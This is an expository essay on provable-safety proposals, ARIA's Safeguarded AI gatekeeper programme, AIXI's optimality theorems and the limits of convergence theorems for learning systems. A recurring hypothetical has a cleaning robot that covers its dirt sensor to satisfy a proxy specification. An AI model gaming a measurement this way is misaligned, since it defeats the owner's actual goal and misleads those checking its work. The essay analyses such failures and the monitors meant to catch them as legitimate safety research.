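The cleaning robot's specification might require at least 95% of the floor to be free of dirt every evening. A world model that includes the sensor would predict that covering it leaves the floor dirty, so the verifier would reject the robot. But if the modeller assumed that the floor is clean whenever the sensor detects no dirt, the verifier would accept the robot, and its proof would be correct relative to that model.

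Unlike the convergence proof, this method doesn't depend on how the system learned. The verifier can even check individual outputs, such as a plan for the next hour, while treating the AI system that produced them as a black box. Such a guarantee validates a system or its outputs, and the architecture may be almost irrelevant.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from none, through learned black-box simulators and causal models that experts have fully audited, to formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics. The top level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A limit on the voltage that a controller sends to a motor might be such a specification. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to proofs short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees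 require at least a known bound on how much of the system's behaviour the verifier has left unchecked. Developers can mix levels, such as a strict model for the sensors and a looser one for the people in the house.

Predicting exactly what people will do is probably impossible, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest often using a model that contains a set of things a person might do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. A larger set makes the specification harder to satisfy. For example, no robot could be shown to keep a carpet clean if the set includes an owner who empties a bag of soil onto it every evening.

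A model can also include a probability that it is wrong. If that probability is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens as n grows. For a robot that acts once per second and an ε of one in a million, it is about 92% for one day and about 7% for thirty days. The robot may do much better than 7%, but the proof would no longer provide much assurance. Someone must also justify the value of ε, which takes observations as well as mathematics.

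A specification based on the sensor reading relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and proxies tend to fail when a system optimizes for them (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues discuss learning the specification from human behaviour instead, but they note that most sources of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different goals. For example, recordings of an owner who never covers the sensor would fit both "keep the floor clean" and "keep the sensor reading low".

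A more modest specification would forbid the robot from touching its sensor. This rule is easy to state and would prevent the failure in the example, but the robot could satisfy it by parking on a clean tile.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to monitor, while the system is running, whether the model's assumptions hold. In their self-driving car example, a backup system takes over when monitors detect conditions outside the model. The backup has to meet fewer requirements, under weaker assumptions. This helps with new inputs if the monitors detect them early enough and the backup's weaker assumptions are true.

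### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had made a bolder case the year before. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. It claims that people can precisely model the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems" as formal systems. In the world it envisions, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and the chips that run AI would run only programs that came with one.

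Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They cite a program of about 300 lines that can check any proof in standard set theory. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and people would only need to trust the small checker, the hardware it runs on and the specification. They expect the programs to be ordinary code in most cases, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would extract these and rewrite them as verifiable code. They concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. Their alternative is to have a different AI analyse the trained network from outside.

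Tegmark and Omohundro support their claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI with Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They note that computers have finitely many states and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI might find.

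If a finite machine is completely described and no proof of its safety exists, then it is unsafe, because one could in principle check all its states and find either a proof or a violation. This doesn't hold for a machine acting in a world that is incompletely described. If the axioms about human biology don't settle whether a molecule is harmful, there will be no proof that it is safe, even if it is. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. So the theorem supports building computers whose security people can prove, but it doesn't show that everything without a proof is dangerous.

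### Objections and replies

Sceptics of these proposals object that proofs concern symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. This extends Fetzer's old point about programs to drones and laboratories. They add that today's drones and DNA synthesis machines come with no proofs that they can't cause harm. Such proofs would be commercially valuable, so one would expect some to exist already if they were nearly within reach. The absence of such proofs is a reason for low expectations in the near term, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI makes proofs much easier to produce.

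Even if proofs took less work, we would still lack the models they depend on. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, University of Illinois researchers achieved a leading result by simulating 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, which is far simpler than a human cell. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so the problem is real even though the figure is not a forecast.

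A perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough either, because a prediction also needs data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so people have to infer them from observations and allow for the uncertainty. This approach is sensible, but it makes the guarantee partly empirical, because a proof that starts from measurements can't be more certain than the measurements.

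Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally to combining a world model, specification and verifier. He thinks this leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people analysed the threats directly, by asking what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

The proponents' best reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Moving a problem can also be progress if it becomes easier to solve. A two-page model of who can log in to a computer is easier to examine than millions of lines of code. But a model of everything that might happen in a home could be as hard to examine as the robot itself, in which case moving the problem achieves little.

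Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model adequately. This argument is less convincing because an attacker only needs to predict the outcome of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network, where nobody could audit it.

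Many of the objections are weaker when the property is narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues list several modest near-term goals, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Proving that a synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list mostly requires comparing strings of letters, without simulating any bodies. The proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, but it would still be worth having.

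This reply doesn't justify the demand in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper that designs be provably safe for humans, and it covers only part of the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. They also mention a specification that limits how harmful the molecules found by automated medical research can be, and a household robot that adapts to its users while ensuring they come to no harm. Proofs for these would require the biological knowledge or the model of the home that the critics say is missing.

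Even a correct proof may also not apply to the machine in use. A buyer who receives a DNA synthesizer and a proof about its design still has to know that the manufacturer followed the design and that nobody has tampered with the device since. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-detecting hardware for this reason. The user of an AI service on a distant server can't inspect the hardware and has to rely on other evidence of what is running there.

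Despite the title of his talk, Hatfield-Dodds favours using formal verification alongside other methods. But he doesn't expect explicit, verified software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at, so some unverified systems would remain in use. He also thinks even small language models have far too many weights for existing verification tools.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

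The largest practical attempt described in these debates is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme, whose first director was Dalrymple, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

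The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning systems that would use them, and applications. In November 2025 it dropped the main machine learning project. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the project to the mathematical tools.

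ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, but let the existing projects finish. One of these, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, concerns the supply of medicines. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and looked for places where AI with guarantees would be useful. They are now working with companies to build and test such systems. The interviews illustrate how much work goes into finding out what a model should contain before anything can be proved.

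Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to strengthen society's resilience, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

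This change of direction fits the critics' view of where proofs work best, because a firewall's job is easier to formalize than a household robot's. The stated reasons for it, though, are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Ammann still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, so the change is not a concession that guarantees about the physical world are impossible.

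The new thesis also addresses several of the objections. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to examine these. Another part is about how a regulator or customer could know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, and how the people affected by a system could help decide its specification. So far, these are mostly research questions rather than results. By late 2026, ARIA had moved the programme into a research area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", and ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* listed it there as open.

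## What do optimality theorems about idealised agents show?

AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has the most developed theory of any general agent. De los Riscos and colleagues use it as one of four case studies in their comparative framework. Its theorems are about how much reward the agent gets, so they are closer to what people want than a proof that its learning converges. If strong theorems can validate a design, they should be able to validate AIXI.

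### AIXI

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life, and its expectations cover every environment that a computer program could simulate. The planning part of the formula comes from Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and the version of the weights used here from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*:

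aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all programs p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) begins with e₁…eₘ

- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- aᵢ is the action at step i, eᵢ is the percept that follows it, and rᵢ is the reward in that percept.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program.
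- p is a program that reads actions and prints percepts, so it acts as a possible environment. |p| is its length in bits.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the weight that AIXI gives to a sequence of percepts, given the actions.

Each max picks the best action for one step, and each Σ sums over the percepts that might follow. AIXI learns because programs that contradict its past percepts drop out of the sum. If only two programs still fit those percepts, one of 10 bits and one of 13, the shorter one counts eight times as much.

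No computer can evaluate this formula. Calculating ξ requires knowing which programs will eventually print the required percepts, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can identify all of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how running more programs for longer gives rising estimates of ξ, but one never learns how close an estimate is. Even if ξ were known, planning 20 steps ahead with ten actions and ten percepts would require comparing 10⁴⁰ possible futures.

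### Hutter's two theorems

Hutter's first theorem is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy (a rule for choosing actions) gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. This follows because AIXI maximizes a weighted average of its rewards across environments, and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that was no worse in any environment and better in at least one would have a higher average, but AIXI's is already the highest.

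Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it is a weak one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

The second theorem gives a stronger guarantee. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in each of them. Hutter proves that if a class is finite or countable, contains the true environment, and has a self-optimising policy, then the policy that maximises the weighted average reward over the class is also self-optimising.

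Hutter shows that the last premise holds for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, as in the tables of the value-iteration module. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state repeatedly, so the agent can recover from any mistake. An agent that runs for a million steps can then act at random for the first 10,000 to learn the probabilities and follow the best plan afterwards. It loses at most 1% of the available reward by exploring, and the remaining error in its estimates is also on the order of 1%.

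If the agent discounts future rewards, it also has to look further ahead as it ages. The usual discount γⁿ prevents this. At γ = 0.9, all rewards more than 44 steps away together count for less than 1% of the total, so a long period of exploration is never worthwhile.

The guarantee can also take a long time to become informative. Hutter's bound on the average shortfall has the prior weight of the true environment in its denominator. Suppose that weight is one in a million, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the constants in the bound are all 1. The bound is then a million divided by the cube root of the number of steps, which drops below 1, the largest shortfall possible, only after 10¹⁸ steps. At a million steps per second, that would take over 30,000 years. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

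The second theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI, because AIXI's class contains all computable environments. In one of them, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In another, the doors are swapped. No policy does well in both, so no self-optimising policy exists for the class.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

That leaves Pareto optimality, which Leike and Hutter showed to be trivial in the class of all computable environments. Take any policy A, such as one that never does anything, and suppose that some policy B beats it in the Pareto sense:

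1. A and B must differ somewhere, so there is a history that both could produce, after which they choose different actions.
2. Construct an environment that replays the percepts of this history and then looks at the next action. If it is A's choice, the reward is 1 forever, and otherwise it is 0 forever.
3. This environment is computable, because a program only needs to store a finite history and one action. It therefore belongs to the class.
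4. A does better than B in this environment, so B doesn't beat A after all.

AIXI therefore shares its Pareto optimality with the policy of doing nothing. In some smaller classes of environments, Pareto optimality does rule out some policies. If cleaning earned more than covering the sensor in every environment of a class, a robot that always covered its sensor would not be Pareto optimal there. But Leike and Hutter note that the environment in step 2 needs only finitely many states, so restricting the class to finite problems isn't enough to make the theorem informative.

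### A prior that stops exploration

Their other result is about the weights, which depend on the choice of U. A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they like:

1. Choose a computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly as the original ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation.
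3. Mix the two, with weight 1/2 on hell and ε/2 on the original ξ. Some universal machine produces weights like these.
4. While the agent presses left, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts. No evidence can shift the balance between them, and the agent stays about 99% confident in hell.
5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects this to be worth more than 0.01.

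If the left button gives a reward of 0.02 and the right one gives 1, the agent never finds out. Its beliefs can still converge in the sense that it learns to predict the rewards of its own actions correctly, but it never learns about the actions it doesn't take.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. Changing the universal machine adds only a constant to the number of mistakes, because a predictor is shown the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it took.

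AIXI also maximizes a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, the average reward across computable environments, weighted by ξ. But this holds only when the weights come from the same universal Turing machine U that AIXI uses. Under another machine's weights, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter accept the objection that such a machine is unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes it. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run any program for the ordinary machine with only 7 extra bits, so requiring short translations from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one doesn't exclude it. Requiring them in the other direction excludes only dogmas that take a long program to state. Both requirements also depend on someone's choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that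 AIXI is a relative theory, although they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

### Asymptotic optimality and traps

One remedy for too little exploration is to require more of it. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the difference between its expected future reward and the best possible future reward goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average of this difference over time.

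AIXI is neither weakly nor strongly asymptotically optimal. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves it when the planning horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its present situation. Once an agent has walked through the wrong door, every policy gets 0 from there, so the agent counts as optimal.

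Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that this isn't just a quirk of the definition. They assume that the true environment never lets the agent's expected reward approach the maximum, and argue as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
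2. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has experienced, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever.
3. The agent would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in that environment. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try everything infinitely often.
4. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something with at least a fixed chance of destroying it, it will almost surely be destroyed. With a chance of one in a thousand per try, its chance of surviving 10,000 tries is less than 0.005%.

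The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it "incapacitated". They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself. But the term also covers an agent that had somehow made itself indestructible. The theorem also sets no limit on how long destruction or incapacitation takes, so an agent could do useful work for a long time first.

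Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable to stop exploring. In their example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of never giving a reward, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount of 0.9, the second button is worth trying at the start, because a plan that does so is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

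A prudent agent may miss a lifetime of better rewards, but the risk is small. The dogmatic agent makes the same kind of calculation and misses much more because its prior is bad. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, so a proof of Bayes-optimality can't show whether an agent is sensibly cautious or too constrained by a bad prior to act well.

One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. The case for its safety therefore depends on the mentor as well as the agent, because someone has to find a mentor who avoids disasters.

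### Regret bounds

Regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the agent, both measured from the first step. An agent that enters a trap therefore keeps accumulating regret. Theorists treat learning as successful if total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, which means the average regret per step goes to zero. Unlike asymptotic optimality, a regret bound also limits how fast regret can grow.

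Such bounds are central to the research agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on a learning theory for AI alignment. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret under some natural prior. She thinks this includes deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, but nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate at which the average regret vanishes.

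Traps are the main obstacle. With the two doors, any algorithm has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two environments, so its regret there is at least half the available reward. Most theorists avoid this by assuming there are no traps or that the environment restarts at intervals. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead lets the agent hand over some decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts by itself only when every hypothesis it still takes seriously implies that the action is safe.

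Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that it is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), so regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more far-sighted. The constant grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, it contains a factor of 1,000, so even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be informative only for an agent that looks about a trillion steps ahead. The proof also requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

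Later work relaxes some of these premises. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure performance by the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, rather than the sum of rewards, because small risks compound over many rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the rate of asking can go to zero.

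*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to ordinary rewards and infinitely many states, with no restarts. It measures regret against the mentor, who may be far from optimal. The agent asks for help when its situation isn't similar to anything it has seen before. This requires a measure of similarity under which similar situations call for similar actions. That assumption could fail for a robot that compares camera images, since an open doorway and a clean glass door can look alike but call for different actions.

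The bound allows total regret to grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With n = 10, halving the average regret takes about four million times as many steps, and a camera image has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem shows that safe learning with help is possible in principle, which is progress on the problem of the two doors, but it doesn't show that a particular robot will learn safely within its working life.

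### When the true environment is not in the class

Hutter's self-optimising theorem and Kosoy's 2019 bound both assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a premise called realizability. The ideal agent AIXI considers every computable environment, so it seems to satisfy this premise if the world is computable. But AIXI itself isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the class that the first one considers, which makes the premise false.

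AIXI also leaves itself out of its model of the world. In the formula, actions are inputs to each program p, so they always come from outside the environment. AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing actions by the same formula, even if somebody is about to rewrite its code. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason. The paper analyses joint AIXI, a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this approach would fail, but the paper derives both positive and negative results.

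Real agents have a milder form of the same problem, because the world is far more complex than any model they can hold. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) therefore allows hypotheses to be incomplete, much like the world models in the previous section that contain a set of things a person might do. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, and the environment may pick any of them each time the agent acts, even adversarially.

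Suppose a true hypothesis implies that cleaning the kitchen earns between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on who is in it, and that cleaning the hall earns between 0.2 and 1. The best guaranteed reward is then 0.6, from cleaning the kitchen. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this figure, so an agent with low regret will average about 0.6 or more. If the hypothesis ruled out almost nothing, the guaranteed reward would be close to 0 and the theorem would be almost useless.

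For tasks that come in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, one theorem shows that total regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. Cutting the bound on average regret tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many episodes, compared with 1,000 times as many under the previous bound. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve a comparable rate is an open question. Each episode also starts afresh, which limits the damage from any trap.

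Researchers call this way of reasoning with sets of distributions infra-Bayesianism. In 2026, an implemented infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents in a test environment with this kind of uncertainty. How an agent should act when there may be traps is still "a big open question" in both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, according to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

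### What a computable approximation showed

Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable relative of AIXI, and described it in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). It replaces AIXI's set of all programs with prediction trees that use only the most recent bits of the history, up to a fixed limit. Smaller trees get more weight, just as shorter programs do in AIXI. If the limit is at least two bits, a tree that uses none of the history gets a weight of 1/2, and one that uses only the last bit gets 1/8. The agent can add up the predictions of all the trees exactly without listing them. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of comparing all of them.

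The longer paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), reports tests on small problems. The agent learned games such as tic-tac-toe and simplified poker from experience, without knowing the rules in advance. It also improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze, but fell well short of optimal play.

These results show that AIXI was a useful source of design ideas, but the theorems about it contributed little to the evidence that MC-AIXI-CTW works. Pareto optimality holds for any class of environments, so it would apply to an agent that planned perfectly with prediction trees, but MC-AIXI-CTW plans only approximately. The tests provide no evidence about how the agent would behave near a trap, because a player who loses at tic-tac-toe can start another game.

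## Do convergence and stability theorems predict how learning systems behave?

Nobody can build AIXI and compare its behaviour with its theorems, but researchers have both theorems and measurements for several learning systems that people do build. When the two disagree, the theorem may be false because its proof contains a mistake, or it may be true but depend on a premise that fails in the actual system. The theorem may also be true and apply to the system but have an irrelevant conclusion, as with the cleaning robot whose learning reliably converged to covering its sensor.

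### Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network is a memory made of N units, each of which is on (V = 1) or off (V = 0). The weight Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The units update one at a time in random order. Each adds up its weights from the units that are on, then switches on if the sum is positive and off if it is negative. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted such a network to recover a whole stored pattern from part of it, such as a bibliographic reference from a fragment.

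His proof that the network settles uses a quantity that he called the energy:

E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, where the sum runs over all i and j with i ≠ j

1. Suppose that the weights are symmetric (Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ) and that only unit i changes, by ΔVᵢ. Each pair that includes unit i appears twice in the sum, which cancels the ½, so ΔE = −ΔVᵢ × Σⱼ TᵢⱼVⱼ.
2. The last sum is the unit's input. If it is positive, the unit can only switch on, so ΔVᵢ = 1 and E falls. If it is negative, the unit can only switch off, so ΔVᵢ = −1 and E falls again.
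3. The network has 2ᴺ states. Since E falls with every change, the network can't return to a state it has left, so it must eventually stop changing.

The energy therefore serves as a Lyapunov function. The argument also holds if each unit has its own threshold for switching on, as long as E includes a term for the thresholds.

Two units are enough to show that both premises matter. Suppose each unit copies the other, with weights of 1 and thresholds of 0.5. If one is on and the other is off, updating either one makes them agree, and they stay that way. But if both always update at once, they swap states forever. Now suppose the first unit copies the second, while the second takes the opposite state to the first. The weights are then 1 and −1, so they aren't symmetric, and the pair cycles through off-off, off-on, on-on and on-off even when the units update one at a time.

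Larger networks often settle even without symmetric weights. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights and found that they usually reached a stable state. Occasionally they entered a short cycle or wandered among a few similar states. A system that violates a theorem's premise may therefore still behave as the theorem predicts, though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

To store a pattern, Hopfield added 1 to the weight between two units if they were in the same state in that pattern, and subtracted 1 if they were in different states. This always gives symmetric weights, so the theorem applies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network settles on a stored pattern. The rule also tends to make each pattern's mirror image (with on and off exchanged) stable. With 5 patterns in 30 units, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, about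 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the other 5% very close to a stored pattern.

The false memories become a bigger problem as the network stores more patterns. A network of 100 units nearly always recalled 5 patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than 5 wrong units, and the rest led to quite different states. Hopfield concluded that recall gets severely worse beyond about 0.15N patterns, where N is the number of units. When he stored 500 patterns in 100 units, none was stable. The proof that the network settles still applied, because the weights were still symmetric.

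Hopfield's theorem is true and its premises hold, but it does not address recall, which is what matters for a memory. He also made a rough calculation of recall, treating the interference between patterns as random noise. For 10 patterns in 100 units, he predicted that about 40% would be perfectly stable, and in the simulation about 60% were. That prediction is mediocre, but it is more useful than the exact theorem because it estimates how well the network retains its stored patterns.

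### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. The step size η sets how far each adjustment goes. Take a single parameter x with the loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so the update is

x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The error shrinks if η is below 2/λ, which is 0.2 when λ = 10. With η = 0.15, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the parameter changes sign at each step but approaches zero. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and an error of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 steps.

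A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest curvature at a given point is called the sharpness. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) restates the classical descent lemma: if the sharpness never exceeds some bound ℓ and the learning rate η is below 2/ℓ, every step reduces the loss until the slope is zero.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training many kinds of networks. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η. The parameters then began to oscillate more and more widely, as the theory of the parabola predicts, and the loss rose. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, and the loss continued to fall over the long run, with many short increases.

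A tiny step size can keep the premise of the descent lemma true, but training can then take far more steps. For the image-recognition network VGG, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues calculated that the step size would have to be below 0.0009 to stay under the threshold throughout training, which would then take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps. The sharpness threshold for a step size of 0.16 is 12.5, while sharpness would have reached 2,227.6 along the path taken with the smaller steps.

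The descent lemma is true, but its premise fails at the step sizes people would use in practice. Practitioners also inferred more from the theory than it proves. A step size above 2/λ makes gradient descent diverge on a parabola, but a network's loss is only approximately a parabola, and only near the current parameters.

Damian and colleagues explain what happens further away. Let x be the displacement in the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the threshold, they get approximately:

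- new x = −(1 + ηy)x
- new y = y + η(α − ½βx²)

α is the rate at which ordinary training increases the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation reduces it. When y is positive, x changes sign and grows at every step. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the second equation makes y fall. Eventually y becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the sharpness rises while x is between −2 and 2 and falls outside that range. The classical analysis includes only the first equation, so it predicts the start of the oscillation but not the feedback that limits it.

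Damian and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training approximately follows the path of a method that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. These conditions include continuing upward pressure on the sharpness and only one unstable direction. Networks often have several unstable directions at once, and the exact dynamics can then be chaotic.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) therefore describe only the average path. They observe that the sharpness stays near 2/η and work out how large the oscillations must be to keep it there. This gives a differential equation, the central flow, for the smoothed path of the parameters. In their example, an image-recognition transformer, the predicted path stayed close to the real one, while the classical approximation drifted away.

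The derivation is informal, and one of its main ingredients is an experimental result. It still predicts the behaviour of real networks much better than the descent lemma does. Rigorous work has mostly covered simpler cases. For example, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a single function to reproduce the effect. Theorists are still working on the problem, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

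This may not apply to large models, for two reasons. First, nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. Second, these measurements are of full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, whereas developers nearly always use a small random sample. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that with random samples the sharpness doesn't always settle at a particular value, though large steps still lead to lower sharpness.

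### Adam's convergence proof

Developers of large networks mostly use methods more elaborate than gradient descent. The most popular is Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2015. It keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares, and changes the parameter by −αm/√v at each step. Dividing by √v makes the steps smaller when recent slopes have been steep. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, determine how long m and v retain old slopes.

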